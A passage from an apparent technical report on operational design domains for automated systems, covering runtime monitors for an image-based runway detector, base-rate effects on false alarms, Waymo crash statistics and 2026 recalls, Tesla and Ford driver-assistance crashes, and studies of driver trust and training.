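### Exits and unfamiliar inputs

Fraunhofer IKS's *What happens when AI fails to deliver?* argues that even an unreliable AI component can be useful if the system around it monitors the ODD. As with the weld camera, an ODD monitor cannot replace a monitor that detects out-of-distribution inputs. The table shows the four possible combinations for the runway detector.

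| | Similar to the training data | Unlike the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD | An ordinary approach in clear daylight: no alarm needed | A picture from a camera with a noisy sensor: only an out-of-distribution monitor should react |
| Outside the ODD | A roll of 12 degrees, if the training set still included such pictures: only an ODD monitor should react | An approach in dense fog: both should react |

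Dario and colleagues tested a monitor for each kind of event. The ODD monitor checks the aircraft's position and angles. The out-of-distribution monitor measures each picture's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixels are) and amount of edges, and rejects the picture if any of these is extreme compared with the training set. A third monitor checks values inside the model for patterns that differ from those of correct detections. The figures below, for the 2,212 ordinary test pictures, are derived from their results.

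| Monitor | Pictures rejected | Model's errors caught | Rejected pictures that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 20.5% | 23% | 22% |
| Out-of-distribution | 19.1% | 20% | 21% |
| Model's internal values | 10.6% | 20% | 38% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 24% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the three monitors complement one another, since together they catch about half of the errors, but they do so by rejecting 41% of the pictures. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught 41% of the errors, so the gain over chance is only about 7 percentage points. Only the monitor that examines the model's internal values is clearly better than chance at finding errors in ordinary pictures. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good pictures for use in safety-critical systems.

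An ODD monitor can also miss an exit. The written ODD excludes fog, but the data set has no weather data, so the ODD monitor checks only the approach cone. When the team added artificial fog to the pictures, the aircraft's recorded position and angles stayed the same, so the ODD monitor did not detect the exit. The out-of-distribution monitor did react to the fog, but its results were mixed for other kinds of image damage.

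| Pictures | Model's error rate | Rejected by the out-of-distribution monitor | Model's errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20% | 19% | 20% |
| Light fog | 24% | 40% | 37% |
| Medium fog | 26% | 79% | 76% |
| Dense fog | 29% | 95% | 96% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 19% | 16% |
| Strong frosted blur | 41% | 72% | 70% |
| Medium sensor noise | 60% | 100% | 100% |

The monitor's detection rate for fog rises from 40% to 95% as the fog thickens. In every row, however, the share of errors caught is close to the share of pictures rejected. The monitor detects fog but does not predict which pictures the model will get wrong. Even in dense fog, the model was right 71% of the time.

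The medium frosted blur is more worrying because it nearly doubled the model's error rate, yet the monitor rejected no more of these pictures than of unaltered ones. Examining the model's internal values caught only about 16% of the errors. With the strongest sensor noise, the model was wrong on 82% of the pictures, and the same method caught only 6% of those errors.

Torens and colleagues got better results from a physical version of this test. On their last flight, they stuck three layers of transparent tape over the drone's lens. The planned altitude, speed and camera angle were within the ODD. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the measure of edges never exceeded 0.01 with the tape and never fell below 0.1 without it. Any threshold between these values would have separated all the taped images from the untaped ones.

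They found this by analysing one kind of blur after the flight. Dario and colleagues found that their monitor, which uses the same four properties, works for some kinds of damage and fails for others. A team that tested only with tape might reasonably conclude that it had solved image blur.

### Recognising conditions from a picture

A drone can measure its altitude directly, but no simple sensor can detect faded lane markings or a hard-to-read sign. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested whether general models that process both images and text could recognise such conditions without special training. They collected ten photographs for each of 232 conditions, ranging from types of road marking to hail, and asked the models which conditions each picture showed.

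The best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, recognised 73% and 72% of the labelled conditions. The wording of the prompt made a large difference. GPT-4o recognised 40% when the prompt listed all the conditions, and 73% when the team divided the task among five "experts" told to reason step by step. It recognised 22% when the prompt told it to identify the type of street first and then look only for suitable conditions. Ünal and colleagues suggest that a mistake in the first step carried over into the second.

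If flooded roads are outside the ODD, a monitor that recognises flooding from a single picture 73% of the time misses more than a quarter of these exits. Ünal and colleagues consider this too unreliable for use in a moving car. They recommend the models for work such as checking a route in advance, where a person can correct mistakes. The best prompt also requires five requests and about 24,000 tokens of text per picture, which is a lot for a car that needs an answer immediately. Both models are old, and current ones may do considerably better.

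This test cannot measure false alarms, because each photograph has only one label and may show other conditions too. On a second set of street scenes with more complete labels, 18% of the elements that GPT-4o reported were wrong, as were 29% of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro reported. Gemini had the higher recall, finding 98% of the elements actually present, while GPT-4o found 92%. That set contains mostly common elements such as roads and standard signs, so these figures probably overstate how well both models perform. Ünal and colleagues warn that a false alarm could make a car stop for no reason, which is dangerous in dense traffic.

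### Why most alarms can be false

Even a monitor that sounds accurate can produce mostly false alarms if exits are rare. Suppose a car is outside its ODD 1% of the time. Its monitor detects 95% of those moments and raises a false alarm in 5% of the moments inside it. Over 100,000 moments, the results would be as follows.

| | Outside the ODD | Inside the ODD | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 950 | 4,950 | 5,900 |
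| No alarm | 50 | 94,050 | 94,100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Only 950 of the 5,900 alarms, about 16%, are true. The monitor is still informative, because an alarm raises the probability of being outside the ODD from 1% to 16% and the absence of one lowers it to about 0.05%. But a driver who takes over at every alarm would do so needlessly five times out of six.

The share of the same monitor's alarms that are true would depend on how often the car is outside its ODD. If the car were outside 10% of the time, 68% of the alarms would be true, but at 0.1% only 2% would be. In a test with as many exits as normal moments, 95% would be true. Researchers who stage exits in half of their trials therefore need to report detection and false-alarm rates separately, so that others can work out what to expect in real use.

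In the original example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below about 1% for more than half of the alarms to be true. The rate in the runway experiment was far higher. Its out-of-distribution monitor rejected 19% of the unaltered pictures and 95% of those with dense fog. If 1% of pictures showed dense fog and the rest were like the unaltered set, only about 5% of the monitor's rejections would be due to fog. In the earlier worked example of total risk, the system was safer without its monitor when the false-alarm rate was above about 8%, which is less than half the rate in the runway experiment.

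A designer could require two alarms in a row before the system acts. If the monitor's mistakes were independent from one moment to the next, this would reduce false alarms to 0.25% and detection to about 90%, and 78% of the double alarms would be true. But successive pictures are similar, so low sun that causes one false alarm will probably cause the next. The rule also delays the response: if the moments are a second apart, a car at 25 metres per second travels another 25 metres before the system acts.

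Delay matters less for a drone that can hover for several seconds before landing, so the DLR team considers its network's speed of up to 15 images a second sufficient. The team reports no detection rate, false-alarm rate or delay for the ODD monitor as a whole. Dario and colleagues judge each picture separately, so their results don't include a delay measurement either.

*Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* proposes gaining time with monitors that predict from a sequence of observations whether a system is about to leave its ODD. The paper defines the ODD as the conditions in which using the model does not endanger the system, so the monitor has to learn when the model is safe to use rather than check a list that engineers wrote.

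Detecting an exit is useful only if the response makes things safer. The DLR monitor was not connected to the drone's autopilot. In its design, a warning light comes on and a counter shows the pilot how many recent images fell outside the ODD, and the pilot decides whether to abort the flight. Dario and colleagues rejected pictures but did not simulate what the aircraft would do without them. An aircraft might be fine if it loses its view of the runway for one picture but have to abort the landing if it loses it for 40% of the approach. Neither experiment therefore shows whether a fallback reduces harm. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) describes a project that combines ODD monitoring with simulated rain, snow, fog and changing daylight. A simulator like this could also be used to test the fallback.

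### With and without a written ODD

None of these experiments compares the same system developed with and without a written ODD. Torens and colleagues compared one network under different conditions, and Dario and colleagues compared one model with different monitors. These designs can show that conditions affect performance and that a monitor catches some errors, but not that writing an ODD led the engineers to build a better system.

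Bougacha and colleagues come closest. At an airport with several runways, an aircraft lined up with one may also be nearly lined up with another, so they labelled each runway separately. A runway was inside the ODD if the aircraft's position and angles were within the limits for that runway, and "extended" if any of them exceeded a limit but stayed within twice the permitted range. They then trained two detectors with the same design and settings, one to find only the runways inside the ODD and the other to find the extended ones as well.

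The table lists their mean average precision, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the runways, locates them more accurately and makes fewer false detections.

| How the team scored the detectors | Trained inside the ODD only | Trained on extended runways too |
|---|---|---|
| Only runways inside the ODD count | 0.697 | 0.627 |
| Extended runways count as well | 0.650 | 0.694 |
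| Extended runways are optional | 0.688 | 0.698 |

The first detector's higher score in the first row may not mean that training strictly within the ODD improves performance there, because the scoring rule penalizes the second detector for correctly finding extended runways. The last row removes most of this penalty, and the second detector scores slightly higher. The second detector found 7,808 of the 8,178 extended runways. The first found 4,632, even though it had not been trained to find them.

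The strict training therefore made the detector ignore runways outside the ODD more often, but did not clearly make it better at finding those inside. Ignoring them may be an advantage if the aircraft must not land on the neighbouring runway. But if an aircraft drifts slightly out of the cone, it would be better for the detector to keep working while the pilot or autopilot corrects the approach. Engineers who want both could train on data from just beyond the boundary and use a separate monitor to enforce the limit.

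Both detectors come from a team that already had a written ODD and used it to generate and label the pictures. To measure the effect of the document itself, researchers could give a dozen teams the same task, budget and access to data, and require a randomly chosen half to write an ODD and use it throughout development. The researchers would then test all the systems in the same target domain, including on days when conditions are poor, and count failures inside and outside the stated limits. A weld-inspection model would be much cheaper to test than a car, because a plant could run all twelve systems on the same parts and have human inspectors check the results.

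## Crash records, recalls and accident investigations of deployed vehicles

Deployed vehicles provide far more data, but no controlled comparison of this kind. By the end of June 2026, taxis from Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. These Level 4 taxis crash far less often than human drivers. But in 2026 Waymo issued recalls because some of its cars had driven into flood water or into closed freeway lanes.

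### How often the cars crash

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, published the most independent figures in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers began with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024, according to Collision Repair Mag. They removed duplicates and incidents that did not qualify, such as those off public roads, which left 736 crashes involving automated vehicles from several companies.

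The companies had to report even minor scrapes, but human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They counted a crash if an airbag went off, for example, but not if somebody complained of pain and then left the scene. This standard was met by 159 crashes, 64 of which involved Waymo cars operating without a driver.

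Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same places was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower. If the crashes were independent, the 95% confidence interval for this reduction is roughly 60% to 76%. The interval does not account for errors in judging which crashes people would report. But at the human rate there would have been 203 such crashes, so the researchers would have had to leave out 139 by mistake for these errors to explain the whole difference.

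*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own researchers of 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025. It compared Waymo's cars with human drivers of the same types of vehicle, on the same types of road and in the same locations. Waymo's cars had significantly lower rates of all three outcomes studied, which were crashes with any reported injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a suspected serious injury or death. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the rate of crashes with an injury was 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and the rate of crashes with an airbag deployment was 91% lower (76% to 98%).

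Waymo has since extended the comparison to June 2026 on its website.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row represents about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%. The injury benchmark includes a correction for unreported crashes. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%.

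Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles for a meaningful comparison. American traffic kills a little over one person per 100 million miles, so an average fleet would have had only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven.

The two sets of results differ more in some cities than in others.

| City | IIHS: crashes people would report | Waymo: crashes with an injury |
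|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower | 71% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower | 65% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower | 90% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher | 84% lower |

IIHS had data on few miles of driving in Austin, so its figure there is very uncertain. In San Francisco, the figures may differ partly because IIHS counts minor crashes, which Waymo's injury figure leaves out. For injury crashes across all four cities, IIHS found an 81% reduction, almost the same as Waymo's 82%.

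Raw crash counts would be misleading. The Los Angeles Times, in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, while the rate per mile fell.

### Choosing the right human drivers

A human benchmark has to cover the same kinds of road as the ODD. Suppose people crash five times per million miles on city streets and once per million on freeways, and drive equally far on each, so their average is three. An automated taxi that drives only on city streets and crashes four times per million miles is safer than people on those streets, but it looks worse than the average driver. An automated truck that drives only on freeways and crashes twice per million miles looks better than average, although it crashes twice as often as people do there.

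The choice of benchmark city can matter just as much. In Waymo's data, the benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Comparing Waymo's San Francisco rate with the Phoenix benchmark would lower the reduction in injury crashes from 90% to 66%. Waymo therefore uses local data and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since human crash rates are generally higher in dense districts. It also excludes freeways from the benchmark.

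Crash rates are also easy to compare in the wrong units. A fleet's record counts each of its vehicles that crashes, but national summaries often count crashes, which involve 1.8 vehicles on average. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a driverless fleet's rate with the first figure would make the fleet look much worse than it is.

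Waymo cannot adjust its comparison with human drivers for time of day, because data on how far people drive come as annual averages. Electrek reports that crashes in the dark made up a larger share of Waymo's crashes than of human drivers' crashes in the IIHS study. Waymo's cars may be worse at night, or they may do more of their driving then. To find out, researchers would need to know how many miles each group drove after dark.

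### The ODD or the technology

These data compare Waymo cars inside their ODD with human drivers in similar conditions. Even with a perfect benchmark, researchers could not tell from them how much of the reduction comes from having an ODD. For that, they would need to compare similar Waymo cars with and without one.

They can at least put a limit on one part of the effect. A fleet that stays in the depot during storms avoids crashes that are included in the human benchmark. Suppose the conditions it avoids make up a share *m* of human miles and a share *c* of human crashes. If the fleet is exactly as safe as people in all other conditions, its crash rate is

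(1 − *c*)/(1 − *m*)

times the human average. If people do 5% of their driving in storms and are three times as likely to crash there, staying in the depot lowers the fleet's rate by about 9%. To lower it by 82%, that 5% of driving would have to contain 83% of all human crashes. Avoiding bad weather therefore probably explains little of Waymo's advantage.

The reductions also differ greatly by crash type. In Waymo's data, intersection crashes with an injury are 96% below the human benchmark, but rear-end crashes are only 48% below it. If the reductions came only from a benchmark that was too high by a constant factor, they would be equal. IIHS found that Waymo cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers do, so in most of the remaining rear-end crashes another driver probably ran into the Waymo.

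*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) confirms the general pattern without mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types for all companies that report to the federal government. If one type of crash falls by a larger percentage than total crashes, its share of the total shrinks. In Waymo's figures, for instance, intersection crashes make up about 39% of injury crashes in the human benchmark and 8% of Waymo's own. This method can show which crashes a technology is best at avoiding, but not whether it crashes less often overall.

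*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

Comparing several companies with similar ODDs would help isolate the effect of the technology. IIHS counted 50 crashes involving Waymo's former rival Cruise, but it could not calculate a crash rate because only Waymo discloses its driverless miles.

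Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, where its cars began carrying the public only in November 2025. By the end of that year, the fleet had driven about 170 million driverless miles, mostly on ordinary streets. Several of the failures that followed were on freeways, and no one could have predicted them from the record on ordinary streets.

### Flood water in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected that the water might be impassable and slowed down, but kept going. Waymo described the incident in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety.

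The recall covered 3,791 cars because they share a driving system, and a fault in that system counts as a defect in all of them. The figure is not the number of cars that had driven into water. Waymo can usually correct such a fault without bringing the cars to a workshop.

On the day of the incident, Waymo added restrictions at times and places where faster roads had a raised risk of flooding. It used weather controls and map changes to do this while it worked on a permanent remedy. Waymo calls the limits it changed the "approved scope of operation", which serves the same purpose as an ODD.

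The scope approved before that day allowed the car to be on that road in that weather. The car recognised the water but responded badly, so a better detector would not have prevented the incident. Of the tasks involved in using an ODD, the one Waymo's system failed at was responding to crossing the ODD's boundary.

Waymo said in a statement quoted in IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* that it provides over half a million trips a week in some of the country's most challenging driving environments. It said it was adding software safeguards and limiting access to areas where flash floods might occur.

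The April restrictions depend on predicting where water will collect, and they were apparently not enough. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

### Cones on the freeway

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo described two groups of freeway incidents. In Phoenix, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. The cars did not recognise the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them.

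On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo said the system may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. If it gave those hazards too much priority, it could have detected every cone and still driven between them.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. In June it decided to recall 3,871 cars, and it began installing new software on 16 June. The software recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations so remote staff could give more help to cars that entered construction zones. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and by 29 June all vehicles capable of driverless operation had the new software.

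Freeways were part of the ODD throughout, but it is harder to say whether closed freeway lanes were. If they were, Waymo had approved its cars for a situation they could not handle. If not, the cars left their ODD without responding properly, despite the certification that California requires. The cars' behaviour is the same in both cases, but the first implies a missing behaviour competency and the second a faulty monitor or fallback.

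### California's ban

The June software did not solve the problem. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo's cars had eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. In those three, the cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

At about the same time, another Waymo tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that officers do this by weaving slowly across all lanes with their lights on to clear the road ahead for work or rescue. No sign or cone marks such a closure, and the closed area moves with the police.

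On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned driverless Waymo cars from all freeways in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV noted that the latest incidents occurred despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrections. Waymo replied that the construction zone incidents on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions and that it was working with the state to resume service. It also took its driverless cars off freeways elsewhere in the country.

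The state will lift the ban only if Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. In effect, the state has narrowed the cars' ODD until Waymo can show that they work in the excluded part.

Waymo filed two further recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the only remedy so far is to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that a Waymo followed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and then a collision occurred. Waymo had already corrected this problem with a software update on 6 November, without changing where the cars could drive.

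### One trip in 260,000

Waymo provided more than half a million trips a week in the autumn, or about 2.9 million between 1 October and 9 November. The 11 incidents in closed lanes amount to about one per 260,000 trips. The rate per freeway trip was higher, since most trips did not use freeways. If the incidents were independent, testers would need about 780,000 ordinary trips for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

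The incidents were probably not independent. Seven cars made similar mistakes on one day in May, and three did so on 9 November. When a human driver misreads a row of cones, the next driver may well read it correctly, but cars running the same software can all repeat the mistake. Testers would therefore probably need even more trips.

The crash rates exclude these incidents because none of the 11 involved a collision. A recall can thus reveal a danger before it hurts anybody. However, it cannot show whether the cars drive worse than people, because nobody has a comparable count of human drivers who pass between cones, notice their mistake and leave. A company that monitors its fleet closely may also find and report more incidents than one that doesn't.

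Crash rates can show that a fleet does less harm than human drivers in the conditions it has driven in, while single incidents can show how a system fails and whether its operating limits, its detection or its response was at fault. Both kinds of evidence from Waymo support the argument that a reliability claim holds only for a stated set of conditions. The cars were very good at avoiding collisions at intersections, which they encountered constantly, but much less reliable when water, cones or police officers temporarily changed how a road worked.

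### Narrowing as a remedy

Waymo narrowed the ODD after some of these failures but not after others. The table also includes an earlier recall over school buses.

| Failure | Was the trip inside the ODD? | Did the system recognise the hazard? | Was narrowing the remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, until a permanent remedy was ready |
| Closed ramps in Phoenix, April 2026 | Yes | No | Yes, until Waymo improved its handling of closures |
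| Cones in the Bay Area, May 2026 | Yes | Not reliably | Yes, until new software was ready |
| Closed lanes, October and November 2026 | Yes | Unclear | Yes, with no other remedy yet |
| Police hand signals, 2026 | Yes | At first | No, Waymo changed the software |
| School buses, 2025 | Yes | Yes, in at least one case | No, Waymo changed the software |

The main advantage of narrowing the operational design domain is speed. Waymo restricted its cars on the day of the flood, and one day after the incidents with the cones in May. It took another four weeks to begin installing new software. A company can narrow the domain before it understands the cause of a failure, provided it knows which conditions to exclude and can keep its cars out of them.

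Narrowing a vehicle's operational design domain works better for some boundaries than for others. A ban on freeways is easy to enforce because their locations are fixed and every car has a map. Keeping cars off roads that may flood requires a forecast, and if the forecast is wrong, the car still relies on the same faulty response to flooding that it had before the restriction.

Some hazards are also too common to exclude from an operational design domain. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, Waymo describes a car that slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus in September 2025 and then went ahead before the bus had retracted its stop arm. A taxi service could hardly avoid every street a school bus might use, even if it could avoid freeways for months, so Waymo relied on software. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether that remedy had failed, since most of the violations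 happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place.

Narrowing an operational design domain can also move risk elsewhere. The freeway ban clearly protects construction workers, who might not survive being hit at freeway speed, but it sends some passengers on longer routes through city streets. If a 10-mile freeway trip becomes a 12-mile street trip, Waymo's average rate implies about eight injury crashes per million such trips. No one can yet say whether the freeway trips would result in more or fewer, because Waymo has too few freeway miles for a reliable comparison.

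A car that stops can also create a hazard. During widespread power cuts in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in traffic and caused gridlock. Stopping may be a reasonable fallback for one car, but if a power cut makes hundreds of cars stop at once, they can block the streets that fire engines need.

### When drivers can ignore the limits

Waymo controls where its cars go, but most owners of cars with driver assistance choose where to use it. These systems are usually Level 2, meaning they steer and control speed while a person watches the road. IIHS warns that supervising them is monotonous and that many drivers trust them too much. If the manufacturer states the intended conditions only in a manual, drivers may be able to use the system outside those conditions.

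In May 2016, a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major accidents, concluded in 2017 that the truck driver had failed to yield and that the Tesla driver had relied too heavily on Autopilot. It also criticised Tesla's design for letting drivers stop paying attention for long periods and use Autopilot in ways that went against the company's own guidance. It recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

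A similar crash killed another Tesla driver in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019. Again, the car was on a highway with crossing traffic, although Tesla had designed the steering feature for roads without it. In its 2020 report, the NTSB concluded that Tesla's failure to restrict the system to its intended conditions contributed to the crash.

Tesla argued that limits on where a system can operate do not apply to Level 2 systems because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use them. This is consistent with the driver's legal responsibility to supervise the car. But it relies on drivers judging the system's limits correctly, and the two Florida drivers did not. A car that can identify the road type from its map could have kept the system off.

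That restriction would not have prevented every Autopilot crash. In 2018, a Tesla in Mountain View, California, drove into a damaged barrier on a freeway, killing its driver. The NTSB found that a game on his phone had probably distracted him. Tesla had intended Autopilot for this type of road, so limiting it to freeways would have made no difference. Both the system and the driver supervising it failed within the ODD, and the NTSB's recommendation addresses misuse outside it.

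NHTSA reviewed 956 reported crashes in its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which it closed in April 2024, and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse appeared to have played a part. Although Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis, it had recalled more than two million cars in December 2023 to add warnings and checks on the driver's attention. The update added checks for drivers who used automatic steering away from controlled-access highways, but it did not block this use. NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the changes were sufficient.

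Ford's BlueCruise has a stricter boundary because it allows hands-free driving only on highways that the company has approved and mapped. In early 2024, Ford cars using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at night on interstate highways in San Antonio and Philadelphia, the kind of road Ford allowed, and three people died. NHTSA reported in 2025 that Ford had designed the underlying cruise control not to respond to stationary objects when the car was travelling at 62 miles per hour or more, to reduce false braking.

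A car at 70 miles per hour travels about 63 metres in two seconds, so a driver who looks away briefly may have little time to react to a stopped car. Ford could reduce this danger by making the system brake for stationary vehicles at higher speeds, or by limiting hands-free driving to speeds at which it already brakes for them.

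## Studies of users and engineers

If a car does not enforce its operating limits, they protect only people who know and follow them. Researchers have tested whether drivers do this, mostly in simulators, and have asked engineers how hard the limits are to write down. Drivers can learn a system's limits fairly quickly, but it is much less certain that they then use the system better.

### Trust that matches the system

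Unlike trustworthiness, which is a property of a system, trust is held by the person using it. In *Calibrating Trust through Knowledge*, Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2018) define trust as a person's attitude, shaped by past experience, that something will help them achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable.

Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do. *The More You Know* (2019), a paper on highly automated driving, points out that overtrust is unsafe for the driver and other road users, while distrust can make drivers keep control when the automation would drive more safely.

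Trust can be right on average and still badly calibrated. For example, a system that handles 95% of hazards in clear weather and 20% in fog handles 80% overall if four in five hazards occur in clear weather. A driver who expects it to handle 80% in all conditions is right on average, but relies on it far too much in fog and slightly too little in clear weather. An ODD that excludes fog would correct the more dangerous error. A questionnaire with a single overall rating of trust would not detect either error.

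### Informed safety

Khastgir and colleagues tested whether explaining a system's limits changes people's trust in it. They recruited 56 people, of whom 48 completed the study. Each person sat in the passenger seat of a simulated self-driving car, holding an emergency stop button. A full run lasted about ten minutes and contained five hazards, such as a pedestrian suddenly stepping in front of the car. A weak version of the system could handle one of the hazards, and a strong version four.

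One group of 21 people rode twice with the weak system, and another 12 rode twice with the strong one. Before the second ride, a researcher read participants a script about the system's limits and the reasons for them, for example that cheap cameras have trouble detecting objects in rain, snow and fog.

After each run, participants rated two kinds of trust from 0 to 100%. Trust *in* the system is the belief that it does what it is supposed to do. Trust *with* the system involves working around its limits, as people do when they make phone calls only in rooms with good reception.

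| Measure | Weak system, before briefing | Weak system, after | Strong system, before briefing | Strong system, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system | 32% | 65% | 54% | 71% |
| Trust with the system | 49% | 65% | 54% | 60% |
| Needless stops per person | 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| People who crashed | 21 of 21 | 8 of 21 | 6 or 7 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

The rise in trust in the system and the weak group's changes in stops and crashes were highly significant. The changes in trust with the system and the strong group's changes in stops and crashes were not significant.

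The briefing probably did not calibrate anyone's trust. Before it, people trusted the strong system 22 percentage points more than the weak one. Afterwards the gap was only 5 points, although the strong system could still handle four times as many hazards. The briefing could be defended on the grounds that the researchers described trust in the system as trust that it works as advertised, and a system that fails exactly where the briefing said it would does work as advertised. The ratings would then partly measure how accurate the description was, rather than how capable the system was.

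The crashes complicate the comparison further. A crash ended the run, so everyone in the weak group gave their first trust rating just after crashing. In the second run, 13 of the 21 did not crash, which could have raised their ratings even without a briefing. They also spent longer in the car, so they had more time to make needless stops.

Practice is another possible explanation, because the informed run always came second. In a control group of 15 people whom Khastgir and colleagues did not brief, trust did not change significantly between runs. But this group changed systems for the second run, so nobody rode with the same system twice without a briefing.

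Khastgir and colleagues interpret needless stops as a sign of distrust, but the scoring rules also encouraged them. Participants lost 10,000 points for a crash and 200 for a needless stop, and gained 200 for a necessary one. Under these rules, pressing the button gave a better expected score whenever the chance of a crash was above about 2%.

Khastgir and colleagues propose *informed safety*, which means telling drivers a system's safety limits and how it works, so that they can also recognise dangers nobody listed. The fall from 21 crashes to 8 is encouraging, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the briefing from the effect of practice.

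### Explaining each warning

A later experiment avoided this problem by giving separate groups the same practice but different explanations. *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation* (Matsuo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 45 drivers aged 22 to 28 in a simulated Level 3 car travelling at 80 km/h. The system could not drive in curves with a radius below 230 metres or when visibility was below 40 metres. It normally warned the driver ten seconds before reaching either limit.

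All the drivers first read a manual that included both limits. They then drove through 13 situations that mixed fog and curves, eight of which triggered a warning. One group heard only "Take over!" and another also heard the cause, such as thick fog. A third group heard the cause and, after switching the automation back on, an explanation that included the numerical limit.

In a final trial, the warning failed as the car approached a sharp curve. The system switched itself off at the curve, and drivers who did nothing hit the guardrail about 1.5 seconds later. The researchers then asked the drivers whether the system could drive in each of the 13 earlier situations.

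| Spoken message | Median test score, out of 13 | Took over before the system switched off | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 9 | 4 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Warning and cause | 12 | 5 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Warning, cause and later explanation | 13 | 12 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

The first group read the same precise limits as the others but scored only 9, when guessing yes or no would give 6 or 7 on average. Stating an ODD exactly in a manual was therefore not enough to teach it. Hearing the cause improved test scores but hardly changed what drivers did when the warning failed. The later explanation seems to have made the difference, perhaps because drivers heard each limit four times, shortly after experiencing it.

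With 15 drivers per group, the evidence for fewer crashes is modest. The difference among all three groups is just significant (*p* = 0.044), but the same test on only the groups with 6 crashes and 1 crash gives about 0.08. The drivers in the study also had no other task, whereas Level 3 drivers may legally watch a film. Someone who isn't looking at the road cannot notice a sharp curve, however well they know the limit. Matsuo and colleagues plan to test drivers who are doing another task.

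### Better knowledge, similar decisions

Training for drivers of Level 2 cars had less effect on behaviour. Zhang, Kim and Brennan (2025), in *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding of and Performance*, ran two experiments with 60 drivers each for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. In the first, all drivers watched a video about adaptive cruise control, lane-keeping assistance and a highway system that combines speed control with steering. One group also learned about risks such as overtrust, and another received corrections to its answers on a knowledge test.

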